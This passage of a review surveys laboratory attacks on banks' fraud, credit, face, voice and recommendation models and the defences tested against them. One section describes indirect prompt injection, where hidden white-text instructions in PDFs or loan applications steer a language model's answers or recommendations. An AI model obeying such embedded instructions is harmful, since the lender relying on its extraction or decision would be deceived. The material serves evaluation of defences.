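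With the mask, the attacker could change fewer features but produced more valid flipped records, because every record he flipped was valid. With the rules alone, 73 per cent were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, almost exactly as many as with the mask. The repair step fixed only the instalment, so the unmasked attack could still break other rules, such as the one that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than the total she has ever had. The mask probably prevented this by freezing the account fields.

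FraudBench's total of 2,832.3 flips includes any changed prediction, and the attack is designed to cause errors in either direction. The total may therefore include good borrowers whose altered records made them look risky, which no applicant would want. Because it is a count rather than a share of the records attacked, it can't be compared directly with the attack success rates in other studies.

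### Why the mask helps on one data set and not on another

On IEEE-CIS payments, the mask cut feasible flips (changed decisions with valid records) from 93.7 to 4.3. The drop came from fewer flips overall, not from a smaller share of valid records. The attack flipped nearly 200 decisions without the mask, a little under half of them with valid records, and about four with it, all valid. Under the masked attack, the model also ranked payments almost as well as it did without any attack.

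Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. The earlier theory gives the same result for a weighted sum. On Lending Club data, borrowers control fields that account for much of the prediction. On IEEE-CIS, much of the predictive information is in fields that the payment company computes itself, which a criminal cannot edit directly.

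Kireev and colleagues trained models with every changeable feature blanked out, which provides a rough check on this explanation. On the IEEE-CIS data, accuracy fell from 75.5 to 68.5 per cent, where guessing would score 50. On the Home Credit data, which covers about 300,000 home-loan applicants, it fell from 68.0 to 55.6 per cent. Most of the useful information in the loan data was therefore in fields that they assumed an applicant could alter. This result follows partly from their assumption that 28 of the 33 features were changeable.

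The perturbation budget may also account for some of the protection on IEEE-CIS. With a limit of 0.1, the column for the true category can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and the other columns can rise only from 0 to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest column back to 1, which always restores the original category. FraudBench's rule-abiding attack on card data can therefore change numeric values slightly but can never switch a payment from one type of card to another, even though that may be the easiest change for a criminal to make.

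### Attacks priced in money

Kireev and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every change a price. For IEEE-CIS, they estimated $0.10 to change the type of device, $0.20 for the email domain and $20 for the type of payment card. The total cost c is the sum of the prices of the changes. The attacker's gain g is the value of the payment, and his profit is

u = g − c

The attacker goes ahead only if his net gain, u, reaches a minimum margin. A $200 payment that needs all three changes leaves him $179.70 after costs, but a $15 payment is too small to justify buying a new card.

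The search algorithm developed by Kireev and colleagues uses only the model's scores. At each step it tries every allowed change to a single feature and picks the one that moves the score furthest per dollar. Suppose a new email domain costs $0.20 and lowers a fraud score by 0.10, while a new card costs $20 and lowers it by 0.40. The algorithm changes the email first, because that lowers the score by 0.50 per dollar, compared with 0.02 for the card. Because it moves only between permitted values, it never produces a card that is part Visa and part Mastercard. Kireev and colleagues compared its results with the cheapest possible attacks, found by exhaustive search. The typical attack cost no more than the cheapest one, though a few cost over 100 times as much.

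With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45 per cent of correctly classified cases, averaged over three types of model. A new card costs more than that, so these attacks changed only the device and the email domain, which together cost at most $0.30. A budget of $30 covers a new card and raised the success rate to 57 per cent. With no budget limit, almost every case could be attacked successfully against one neural network, TabNet, and the average profit was about $125.

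IEEE-CIS looks far more vulnerable in these results than in FraudBench. The freedom to switch categories is a likely reason, but the two teams also used different models and feature selections, so it may not be the only one. Kireev and colleagues' method seems closer to what a card thief would do.

The loan figures are harder to believe. The average profit on the Home Credit data was between $400,000 and $600,000 per application, because Kireev and colleagues counted the whole loan as the attacker's gain. That is roughly right for someone who plans to disappear with the money, but an applicant who exaggerates to buy a home and keeps up the payments gains much less.

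The prices are also guesses. Kireev and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of income costs an attacker $1. That fits an applicant who has to obtain the money, but typing a false figure into a form that nobody checks costs nothing. They price a reversible change in official documents at $100, and one that needs a forgery or a permanent change in a person's status at $1,000. They call these scenarios hypothetical and point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on each cost. A model that withstands an attacker who pays the assumed prices also withstands one who has to pay more.

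### Trees and neural networks

Many banks score loans and payments with boosted decision trees, which add the outputs of hundreds of small trees. XGBoost is a widely used version. The main attack in FraudBench relies on gradients and doesn't work on trees, so Zeng and colleagues also used Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that move the score in the attacker's favor. They ran it on the neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, first with all altered records and then after filtering.

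| Data set | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.121; 0.305 | 0.179; 0.360 | 0.139; 0.367 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109; 0.432 | 0.037; 0.548 | 0.063; 0.516 |
| Sparkov | 0.003; 0.625 | 0.109; 0.678 | 0.074; 0.507 |
| CCFD | 0.651; 0.651 | 0.774; 0.774 | 0.728; 0.728 |

If a bank chose a model for IEEE-CIS payments using the unfiltered scores, it would pick the neural network and rank XGBoost last. Using the filtered scores, it would do the reverse. Neither ranking is enough to choose a model. The unfiltered scores include many records that could never reach the model, and the neural network's filtered scores are almost identical to its scores without any attack, so they mainly measure its performance on ordinary records.

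On Lending Club data, Square Attack flipped 290 of XGBoost's decisions, compared with 2,797 for the neural network and 2,836 for the ensemble. This suggests that trees resist small numerical changes better than the neural network does, at least against this attack. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a cut-off value, and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is often too small to cross one. The ensemble, which averaged XGBoost with weaker models, lost this advantage completely.

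The HopSkipJump attack uses only the model's final decisions, like those given to an applicant who is told just "approved" or "declined". On CCFD, it reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.002, whereas Square Attack had left it at 0.774, so a model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Heavy computation limited the HopSkipJump test to three runs on CCFD, two on IEEE-CIS, where the PR-AUC was 0.060, and one on Lending Club, where it was 0.185.

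FraudBench did not test XGBoost against attacks with the rules built in, and it did not test decision-only attacks under those rules. Its comparison of trees and neural networks therefore leaves out the case that matters most to a lender. Kireev and colleagues fill part of this gap, because their search works on any type of model and produces only permitted values. Their attack was profitable against boosted trees, TabNet and logistic regression on the IEEE-CIS data. Logistic regression was the hardest to fool, with an attack success rate at least 50 percentage points lower than for TabNet. It was also the least accurate of the three, at 62 per cent, compared with 83 for the trees and 77 for TabNet.

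He and colleagues found the opposite on data with only numerical fields, where logistic regression was generally the easiest model to attack. The two findings are compatible because many tiny changes to numbers add up in a weighted sum, as the earlier theory predicts, but an attacker who can change only three categories can't use that effect. No type of model is the most robust in general, so a bank would have to test its own model against the changes its customers can make.

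Neural networks differ widely in how well they withstand attacks. Simonetto and colleagues tested five designs on Lending Club loans, using a two-stage attack that obeys all four types of rule. The attack starts with projected gradient descent. If this fails on a record, an evolutionary search repeatedly varies a population of altered records and keeps those that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that break the fewest rules. Altered records could be at most a total distance of 0.5 from the original. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns are for models after adversarial training, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data.

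| Design | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the five designs are within about three points of one another in accuracy on unaltered loans. Under attack, STG keeps most of its accuracy, while the other four lose nearly all of theirs. A lender who compared them only on past loans would see no reason to prefer STG. STG chooses which features to use as it trains, and relying on fewer features may leave an attacker fewer useful inputs to alter, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

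Simonetto and colleagues also attacked the models without enforcing the rules. For models with ordinary training, those results did not predict how well the same models withstood attacks that followed the rules. This agrees with FraudBench's results, although the two teams used different attacks and budgets.

All these attacks either use the model's internals or send it many queries. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok and colleagues, 2025) instead studies card-fraud detectors under attacks that transfer from one model to another. Zeng and colleagues cite it, along with several other works, as evidence that adaptive criminals can get past fraud models, but add that these works use such different data, models and measures that their results are hard to compare.

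### Defences tested on the same data

Zeng and colleagues tried three defences against the strictest attack available for each data set. On every data set except CCFD, this was the attack with rules and mask. The defences included adversarial training and clipping, which pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. They also compared the neural network with the ensemble. The scores are PR-AUC under attack.

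| Data set | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

On Lending Club data, the model with adversarial training performed about as well under attack as the undefended model did without one. Adversarial training helped less on the other two constrained data sets, because the mask on IEEE-CIS and the rules on Sparkov had already removed most of the danger. The tests favoured the defence, because the researchers trained the model on the same type and strength of attack that they used to test it, whereas a criminal could use a different one.

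Clipping failed because an attack that moves each value by 0.1 standard deviations rarely pushes one past the limit of three standard deviations. Clipping can also make fraud harder to detect, because some real frauds have extreme values, and pulling an unusually large payment back towards the average may hide what made it suspicious. This may be why the score on Sparkov fell from 0.501 to 0.326.

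In Simonetto and colleagues' results, adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more resistant to attack, but it badly reduced the accuracy of STG and TabNet, even on unaltered loans. TabNet's accuracy fell to zero, probably because it approved every loan. A model that gave every loan the same answer would score 80 or 20 per cent on the full data, so the figures seem to cover only loans that should have been refused. Adding synthetic loan records to the training data sometimes helped, but no method of generating them worked best for every model design and data set.

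Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet to withstand attackers with different amounts to spend. On the IEEE-CIS data, its accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 77 per cent to 73 per cent when it was trained against attackers with $1, to 69 per cent for $10 and to 66 per cent for $30. At $30, the bank would do better to leave out the three features that attackers can change. A model without them is 68.5 per cent accurate, and changes to those features cannot fool it.

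Under a fixed budget, a fraud worth $20 counts as much as one worth $2,000. Kireev and colleagues therefore also trained models to give more protection to cases with more at stake. On Home Credit, the loosest version of this defence cut the success rate of attacks by 40 per cent without reducing accuracy. Training against a fixed budget did little on that dataset to stop attackers who spend in proportion to the loan, and one model trained this way left them with a higher profit than no defence. The method assumes that the bank can estimate what attackers spend and gain, which the researchers describe as its main limitation.

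### What public data cannot show

According to Simonetto and colleagues, the Lending Club data include only loans that the company had already approved. Rejected applicants, who have the strongest reason to alter an application, are missing. A model trained on these data learns to separate good loans from bad ones among people who passed an earlier check. Nobody can tell from the data how many rejected applicants could have reversed the decision by altering their applications.

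Records of past loans don't show which figures the lender verified. The mask in FraudBench lets income be changed, which is realistic if the lender accepts whatever the applicant types. If the lender asks for payslips or reads the salary from a bank account, a false figure is much harder to maintain, and many of the 2,832.3 flips might disappear. Other flips may involve no deception, as when a borrower asks for a smaller loan and so owes less.

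The fields in CCFD are anonymous, so it is unclear what a criminal would have to do to change them, and a computer program generated both the customers and the criminals in Sparkov. Fraud is also so rare that small tests are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues kept only 10 per cent of each data set and tested on a fifth of that, so the CCFD test set held about 5,700 payments, roughly ten of them fraudulent. The neural network's PR-AUC on unaltered payments averaged 0.683 over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.189, so differences between defences on this data set could easily be due to chance.

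In these experiments, the model also scores each record on its own, at a single moment. A bank can notice that the same device has sent 50 slightly different payments in an hour, and it can retrain its model when a new type of fraud appears. The search by Kireev and colleagues may need to query the model thousands of times to build one altered record, and a real fraud detector would probably block the card long before that. But criminals share what works, and a gang that tries one change on each of a thousand stolen cards might learn as much without any single card standing out.

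Other researchers can't easily fill these gaps, because lenders and card companies rarely publish their records. Simonetto and colleagues searched for real, public data sets that pose a two-class problem and have documented relations between their fields. They found five, of which only Lending Club concerned credit and none concerned card payments.

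## Laboratory attacks on images, documents and voices

Photographs and recordings don't have to satisfy validity rules, but an impostor usually has to get past two of a bank's classifiers, one that checks identity and one that looks for signs of a fake. Many of the experiments on faces and voices test the second classifier, either alone or together with the first.

### How a selfie becomes a match

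Software first finds the face in the selfie, locates points such as the corners of the eyes, and uses them to straighten and crop the picture. A neural network then converts the crop into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training teaches the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for different people. The software makes a second embedding from the portrait on the identity document and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

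similarity = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a·b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. If each list had only two numbers, a selfie at (4, 3) and a portrait at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A stranger's selfie at (5, 0) would score 0.60 against the same portrait. With a threshold of 0.80, the matcher would accept the first selfie and reject the second.

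An impostor needs to move his embedding towards the victim's. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina did this with printed spectacle frames, whose pattern made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone else.

Face-swap programs have made such tricks less necessary. They replace the attacker's face with the victim's in live video while keeping the attacker's expressions and head movements. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that one public photograph and a consumer graphics card are enough. One of the two programs they tested builds the new face from an embedding of the victim's photographs, so the result should score well with a matcher that compares similar embeddings, though they did not test this against an identity document. NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000 offers little reassurance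 about face swaps because it concerns impostors who show their own faces, so the liveness check has to stop the swap.

### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes sent past it

In a presentation attack, the criminal holds a fake up to a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a video playing on a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds recorded or generated video into the bank's app or website in place of the camera's output. An injected video has no paper edges or screen glare, so a liveness check that relies on those clues will miss it. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) therefore proposes a separate check for signs that the video came from software that imitates a camera, without analysing the picture itself.

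Firc and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, does not cover injection. A bank that buys a product certified only under that standard therefore has little evidence of how well the product handles injected video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) names two European specifications that do emphasise injection, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461.

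A passive liveness check scores each frame for odd textures, blurred edges and other traces of synthesis. An active check gives the customer a few seconds to perform an action, such as turning her head or covering one eye. Choosing the action at random rules out a recorded video but not a live face swap, in which a real person makes the movements. Firc and colleagues instead used gestures to force the swapped face into awkward poses, where a passive detector might pick up errors in the swap.

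The researchers recorded six volunteers in 108 sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 with an injected face swap. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 per cent).

The first figure is below NIST's limit of 7 per cent for liveness checks, but two cases are too few to rely on. The same six people made all 72 attacks, and even if the attacks had been independent, the true rate could be almost 10 per cent. The second figure would be a problem for any bank, since about 111 of every 1,000 honest applicants would have to try again or see an employee. Firc and colleagues also discarded sessions that timed out, without recording how many. The system would have refused those too, so including them could lower the share of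 attacks accepted and raise the share of genuine users refused.

The gestures helped the passive detector. Its ROC AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores over all the gestures. ROC AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. The table gives the figures for single actions, separately for a program that uses a model trained in advance for each victim and for one that works from photographs.

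| Action | Pre-trained program | Photograph-based program |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Facial expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

The photograph-based swap was harder to detect when the person covered part of their face than when they sat still. Of the eight comparisons with sitting still, this was the only one whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero, and one such result could arise by chance. The program's feature for keeping a hand visible in front of the swapped face may explain the result, but Firc and colleagues did not run the program with that feature off. Smiling, raising the eyebrows and similar expressions made no clear difference, so a bank that asks customers only to smile may gain very little.

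Attackers also took longer to complete each action, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Response time alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.732. A bank that relied on it would probably also flag genuine customers who have slow phones or limited neck movement.

### Language models that read loan documents

A forged identity card has to get past the document validator. In the Homeland Security test described earlier, only one of seven vendors met the target for false acceptances. Some remote checks also read the document's chip, as *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* notes, and an edited photograph of a passport has no chip.

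A lender can use a language model to extract the figures from payslips and bank statements, or even to recommend a decision, but the model may treat text in the document as an instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) explains that many services join their own instructions, the user's request and the contents of the uploaded file into a single prompt without clearly separating them, so the model may follow instructions in the file. The paper considers an innocent user who uploads a file prepared by someone else. In lending, the applicant could prepare the file herself and the lender would be the victim, but her text would enter the prompt in the same way.

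A clerk might not see an instruction written in white text on a white page, but software that extracts text can still copy it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, points out that extraction discards the layout and display information that could have shown why the text was suspicious.

*Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) tested such instructions on simple multiple-choice questions in PDF files. OpenAI's GPT-4o usually answered two of the questions correctly. When the file also contained an instruction to choose a particular option, the model chose that option, whether the added text was black or white. Across all the tests, white text was less reliable. It sometimes had no effect and sometimes produced an answer that was neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and a multiple-choice question is far simpler than a credit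 decision.

*Janus* (2026) describes an experimental system that is closer to lending. One language model reads a consumer loan application and extracts the name, account, amount, currency and purpose. A second model then recommends approval or refusal. It receives the original application as well as the extracted fields, so an instruction anywhere in the application would reach it. Passing on only the extracted fields would give an attacker much less space for an instruction, since the amount has to be a whole number and the currency a short code. The design does not show whether such an attack would succeed.

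Evidence that applicants could steer a lender's model is therefore thin, and it is unclear how much they would gain. Someone who can edit a payslip can type in a higher salary instead of adding an instruction to the model. Steering would matter more if the model also checked for signs of tampering or compared the payslip with other records. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that searches documents for hidden instructions and reports a very low false-alarm rate in its own evaluation. Visible instructions would need a different defence.

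### Two classifiers for one voice

Speaker verification works much like face matching. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three stages. First, developers train a network on a large collection of voices. The customer then enrols by providing voice samples, which the system stores as an embedding. On each later call, the system compares the caller's voice with that embedding.

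A good clone of a customer's voice can produce an embedding similar to the customer's own, so some banks add a spoofing countermeasure. The caller then gets through only if the voice-match score and the countermeasure score are both high enough.

An attacker can alter a cloned recording to hide the traces of synthesis, but the alteration may also spoil the likeness. In an invented example, the verifier requires a score of 0.70 and the countermeasure 0.50:

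| Recording | Verifier score | Countermeasure score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered clone | 0.85 | 0.30 | Countermeasure rejects it |
| Light alteration | 0.78 | 0.42 | Countermeasure rejects it |
| Strong alteration | 0.62 | 0.52 | Verifier rejects it |

The attacker needs an alteration that satisfies both classifiers, and there may not be one.

*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on both classifiers at once. The attack changes the faintest parts of a cloned recording, where a listener is unlikely to notice, and uses the system's responses to guide further attempts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two verifiers, each paired with three countermeasures, on recordings from a 2019 research collection.

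| Verifier | RawNet2 | RawGAT-ST | RawPC-Darts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Vectors | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| DeepSpeaker | 59 | 71 | 30 |

The attack fooled the countermeasure RawPC-Darts alone 87 per cent of the time and the verifier DeepSpeaker alone 97.5 per cent. If the two results were independent, the attack would have fooled both together about 85 per cent of the time, but it did so only 30 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller with another verifier, X-Vectors. The attack always fooled X-Vectors alone, so the expected rate for X-Vectors and RawPC-Darts together was 87 per cent, and the actual rate was 82. The comparison is rough because the tests of single classifiers used different samples, but it suggests that a countermeasure's value depends heavily on the verifier used with it. On a second set of recordings, the attack fooled DeepSpeaker and RawPC-Darts together 66.5 per cent of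 the time, so the size of the gap also varies with the recordings.

Merging the two classifiers doesn't remove the problem. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) trains one model to separate the right speaker, other speakers and fakes, but several kinds of adversarial recording received mid-range scores that overlapped with those of real people.

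Some newer systems use a language model that processes the audio and produces a written judgement about the speaker. Kamel and colleagues warn in their survey that spoken commands hidden in a recording could steer such a model, much as text in a PDF can steer one that processes documents. They say research on this threat is only just beginning.

### Equal error rate

Raising a detector's threshold rejects more fakes but also more genuine callers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. In this invented example, a detector scores 100 genuine recordings and 100 fakes from 0 to 100, with higher scores for recordings that seem genuine.

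| Threshold | Genuine rejected | Fakes accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 20% | 0.238 |
| 50 | 5% | 12% | 0.215 |
| 60 | 8% | 8% | 0.232 |
| 70 | 15% | 3% | 0.315 |

The EER is 8 per cent at a threshold of 60. Random guessing would give an EER of about 50 per cent.

The last column uses a formula from ASVspoof 5, the latest in a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, define the cost as

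cost = β × (share of genuine rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

β = (cost of rejecting a genuine recording / cost of accepting a fake) × (1 − π) / π

where π is the expected share of fakes. They assume that 5 per cent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine one, so β = 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9. In the example, the cheapest of the four thresholds is then 50, not the one that gives the EER.

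A bank might see one fake in 1,000 calls. With the same tenfold difference in costs, β would be 99.9, and even the threshold of 40 would give a cost of 2.2. Accepting every caller would give a cost of only 1, so the bank would do better to switch the detector off. The detector becomes worthwhile if a false alarm does little harm, such as when a rejected caller only has to answer another security question.

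Researchers also calculate the EER after seeing which recordings are fake, whereas a bank has to choose its threshold beforehand, so a detector with an excellent EER can be useless until its scores are rescaled. The winning entry in one part of ASVspoof 5 had the best score when the threshold was chosen afterwards. But it accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had set in advance, about −0.64, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1. Rescaling the scores largely corrected the fault, as Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) show in *ASVspoof 5*, a later paper with the same main title.

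### Voices made by unfamiliar methods

ASVspoof 5 tested whether detectors could recognise fake recordings made by methods that were absent from the official training data. The main test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes made by 16 such methods. Some of the fakes were also filtered to fool the detector, the speaker verifier or both. On the same kind of data, the organisers' speaker verifier had an equal error rate of about 5 per cent when it only had to separate customers from other real people, and a much higher rate against fakes.

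The best countermeasure trained on the official data alone had an EER of 8.61 per cent. When competitors could also use outside data and large pretrained speech models, the best EER was 2.59 per cent. Two standard detectors that had done well on earlier competitions' data had EERs of 29.12 and 36.04 per cent. The weaker of these used RawNet2, one of the designs that Kamel, Dutta and colleagues attacked, so the high success rates of those attacks against it are weak evidence of how vulnerable the best current detectors are.

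How hard a fake was to detect depended on more than how modern it was. An old method that joins together pieces of recorded speech was the hardest to detect for detectors trained only on the official data, but one of the easiest for those that used outside data and pre-trained models.

After the competition, four of the five leading teams in the open category ran their detectors on samples from older collections. Each column shows the EERs of one team's detector, in per cent.

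| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.37 | 3.30 | 4.23 | 4.33 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.80 | 10.40 | 12.30 | 10.60 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.27 | 17.33 | 16.73 | 26.63 |
| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted speech | 15.73 | 18.70 | 13.13 | 25.57 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.57 | 10.63 | 14.87 | 14.20 |
| Celebrities and politicians online | 14.71 | 13.37 | 10.20 | 6.85 |

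Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors learn the peculiarities of particular data sets. Greater realism can't explain why errors tripled on fakes from 2015. The 16 attack methods in ASVspoof 5 were new to the detectors, but the genuine speech in both the training and test data came from audiobooks, so familiarity with those recordings could still help a detector. In a bank's calls, both the attack methods and the genuine speech would differ from the training data.

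*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) found a similar gap for a combined verifier and countermeasure. The system scored 0.04 on the collection that supplied its training data and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5, on a measure like the one above but extended to cover other real speakers.

Detectors did even worse against newer synthesis methods in *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026), which tested eight existing detectors, without retraining, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. The best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98 per cent, and five of the eight were close to guessing or worse. Against one system that converts one person's speech into another's voice, no detector achieved an EER below 41 per cent. The best detector was trained on ASVspoof 5 data, but so was another with an EER of 51.53 per cent, so the training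 data alone didn't determine the result.

Sharma and Wang also compressed the fakes or added noise to them, but left the genuine recordings untouched. The best detector's EER was 26.7 per cent on unprocessed fakes. It rose to 48.4 per cent when the fakes were compressed as MP3s and fell to 17.4 per cent when they had loud background hiss. It may have fallen because the detector reacted to the hiss, which only the fakes had, instead of the synthesis. The figure for unprocessed fakes is therefore a fairer measure, and it is still far too high for a bank to depend on.

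By contrast, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own product, claims about one error in 1,300 recordings on ASVspoof 5 and a detection cost roughly one-twentieth of the competition winner's. The company ran this test itself, whereas competitors in 2024 could submit only once in the final phase. The competition's leading systems did badly on other collections, so even a perfect score on this one would not show that the product can detect next year's synthesis methods.

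### What the laboratory leaves out

ASVspoof 5 included audio compressed as it would be on a phone line. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector whose EER varied more across methods of attack (0.48 to 7.74 per cent) than across types of compression (2.88 to 4.48 per cent). But the recordings are of people reading audiobooks, who don't hesitate, talk over an agent or call from a car, whereas bank customers may do all three. Some modern compression also uses neural networks, which can leave traces in genuine speech that resemble synthesis. If phone services adopted it widely, countermeasures might reject more honest callers.

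Kamel, Dutta and colleagues also simulated a phone connection, and their attack succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time. They tested only the verifiers in this way, so the result doesn't show whether the alterations that stop a countermeasure from detecting a fake would still work over the phone. Small adversarial changes to audio often fail once a loudspeaker plays them into a microphone, according to the survey by Kamel, Sood and colleagues, but cloned voices don't depend on such fine detail.

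In the attack on both classifiers, the attacker could also make up to 300 attempts with each recording and learn from every response. A bank that locks voice log-in after three failures would prevent most of those attempts. The attacker could practise on a copy of the system, but Kamel and colleagues report that an earlier attack on countermeasures transferred poorly from one design to another. A limit on attempts gives less protection against a plain voice clone if the countermeasure misses that kind of clone altogether, because the attacker doesn't need to practise.

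Real log-ins include checks that these experiments omit, and a criminal who fools the face or voice classifier would still have to get past them. A banking app can refuse to run on a phone whose owner has disabled its built-in protections. Kamel and colleagues say this would block one earlier attack on voice log-ins. The app can also test whether the video comes from a real camera, and the bank may ask for a password or check that the customer is using their usual device.

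## Attacks on customer-preference models and on training data

A bank can use customers' past behavior to predict who might take a credit card, a mortgage or an investment fund. Every card payment leaves a record of the amount, the time and a merchant category code, which shows the type of shop. The bank's app also records which offers each customer opened, accepted or ignored.

One kind of model processes a customer's payments in order and condenses them into an embedding, a list of numbers like the one a face matcher makes from a selfie. Its last layer turns the embedding into a probability, such as the chance that the customer will leave the bank. A recommender also uses the behaviour of other customers. It starts from a table in which the entry for customer u and product i is 1 if she chose the product and 0 otherwise, and learns a score ŷ(u,i) for every pair. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues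 (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, describe a common training method, which mainly tries to minimise

sum over u, i and j of −log σ(ŷ(u,i) − ŷ(u,j))

Here i is a product the customer chose, j is one she did not, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A pair of products adds 0.69 to the sum if their scores are equal, but only 0.13 if the chosen one scores 2 points higher. The app then displays the highest-scoring products that the customer doesn't already have.

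A customer's response to the offers the app shows her becomes part of the next training set. A product that the app never displays gets no clicks, so a 0 in the table may mean only that she never saw it. If someone uses false activity to push a product up the ranking, real customers see it more often and some of them choose it. Their choices can keep it near the top after the false activity stops.

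### A few added purchases

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021), Fursov, Morozov and colleagues tested how far a few purchases could change predictions about a customer. They used records from three financial institutions to predict customers' age groups and whether customers would leave or default on consumer credit. The attacker could not see the bank's model, which was trained on 65 per cent of the data. He trained a substitute on the other 35 per cent and chose purchases that fooled it.

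Some of the attacks replaced past transactions, which a customer can't normally do. The table covers the more realistic attacks, which only added purchases to the end of the customer's history.

| Prediction | Average transactions per customer | Accuracy without attack | Purchases added | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first data set | 86 | 56% | 2 | 55% |
| Age group, second data set | 43 | 66% | 2 | 88% |
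| Leaving the bank | 48 | 67% | 4 | 54% |
| Default | 268 | 86% | 6 | 56% |

The 88 per cent figure may be too high, since another measure in the same paper implies 78 per cent. Fursov and colleagues also call the share of unchanged predictions "adversarial accuracy", which is misleading because it isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy. Some changes turn a wrong prediction into a right one. For the default model, changing 56 per cent of predictions would leave accuracy between 30 and 58 per cent.

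In these tests, the attacker's substitute was the same type of neural network as the bank's model. When Fursov and colleagues used a different type, the attack weakened on two of the four data sets and strengthened on the other two, although they concluded that it became markedly weaker. With the method that added purchases one gradient step at a time, the share of changed predictions fell from 56 to 36 per cent for defaults and from 81 to 20 per cent for the second age data set. It rose from 53 to 70 per cent for the first age data set and from 54 to 57 per cent for customers leaving.

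The amount spent made little difference to the attack's success. An attacker who could add one purchase to each history in the first age data set changed 91 per cent of predictions with a spending limit of 300 and 96 per cent with a limit of 100,000. The model relied mostly on the type of shop, so a small purchase in the right category could be enough to change a prediction. A customer might use this to look likely to leave and get a discount for staying.

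A separate detector distinguished histories with added purchases from unaltered ones with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. However, half the histories in that test were manipulated. If one in 1,000 were manipulated in practice and the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest customers, the bank would get about ten false alarms for each manipulation it caught.

Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, ran a contest in which teams attacked and defended models that predict default from bank transactions. An attacker could change up to ten of a customer's 300 transactions, and each new amount had to be within the normal range for that type of shop. With full access to a neural network, the best team cut its ROC AUC from 0.69 to about 0.25, which the organisers estimate takes about two weeks. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the altered inputs made the model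 usually rank defaulters as safer than customers who repaid. When teams attacked one another's models without seeing them, the AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average.

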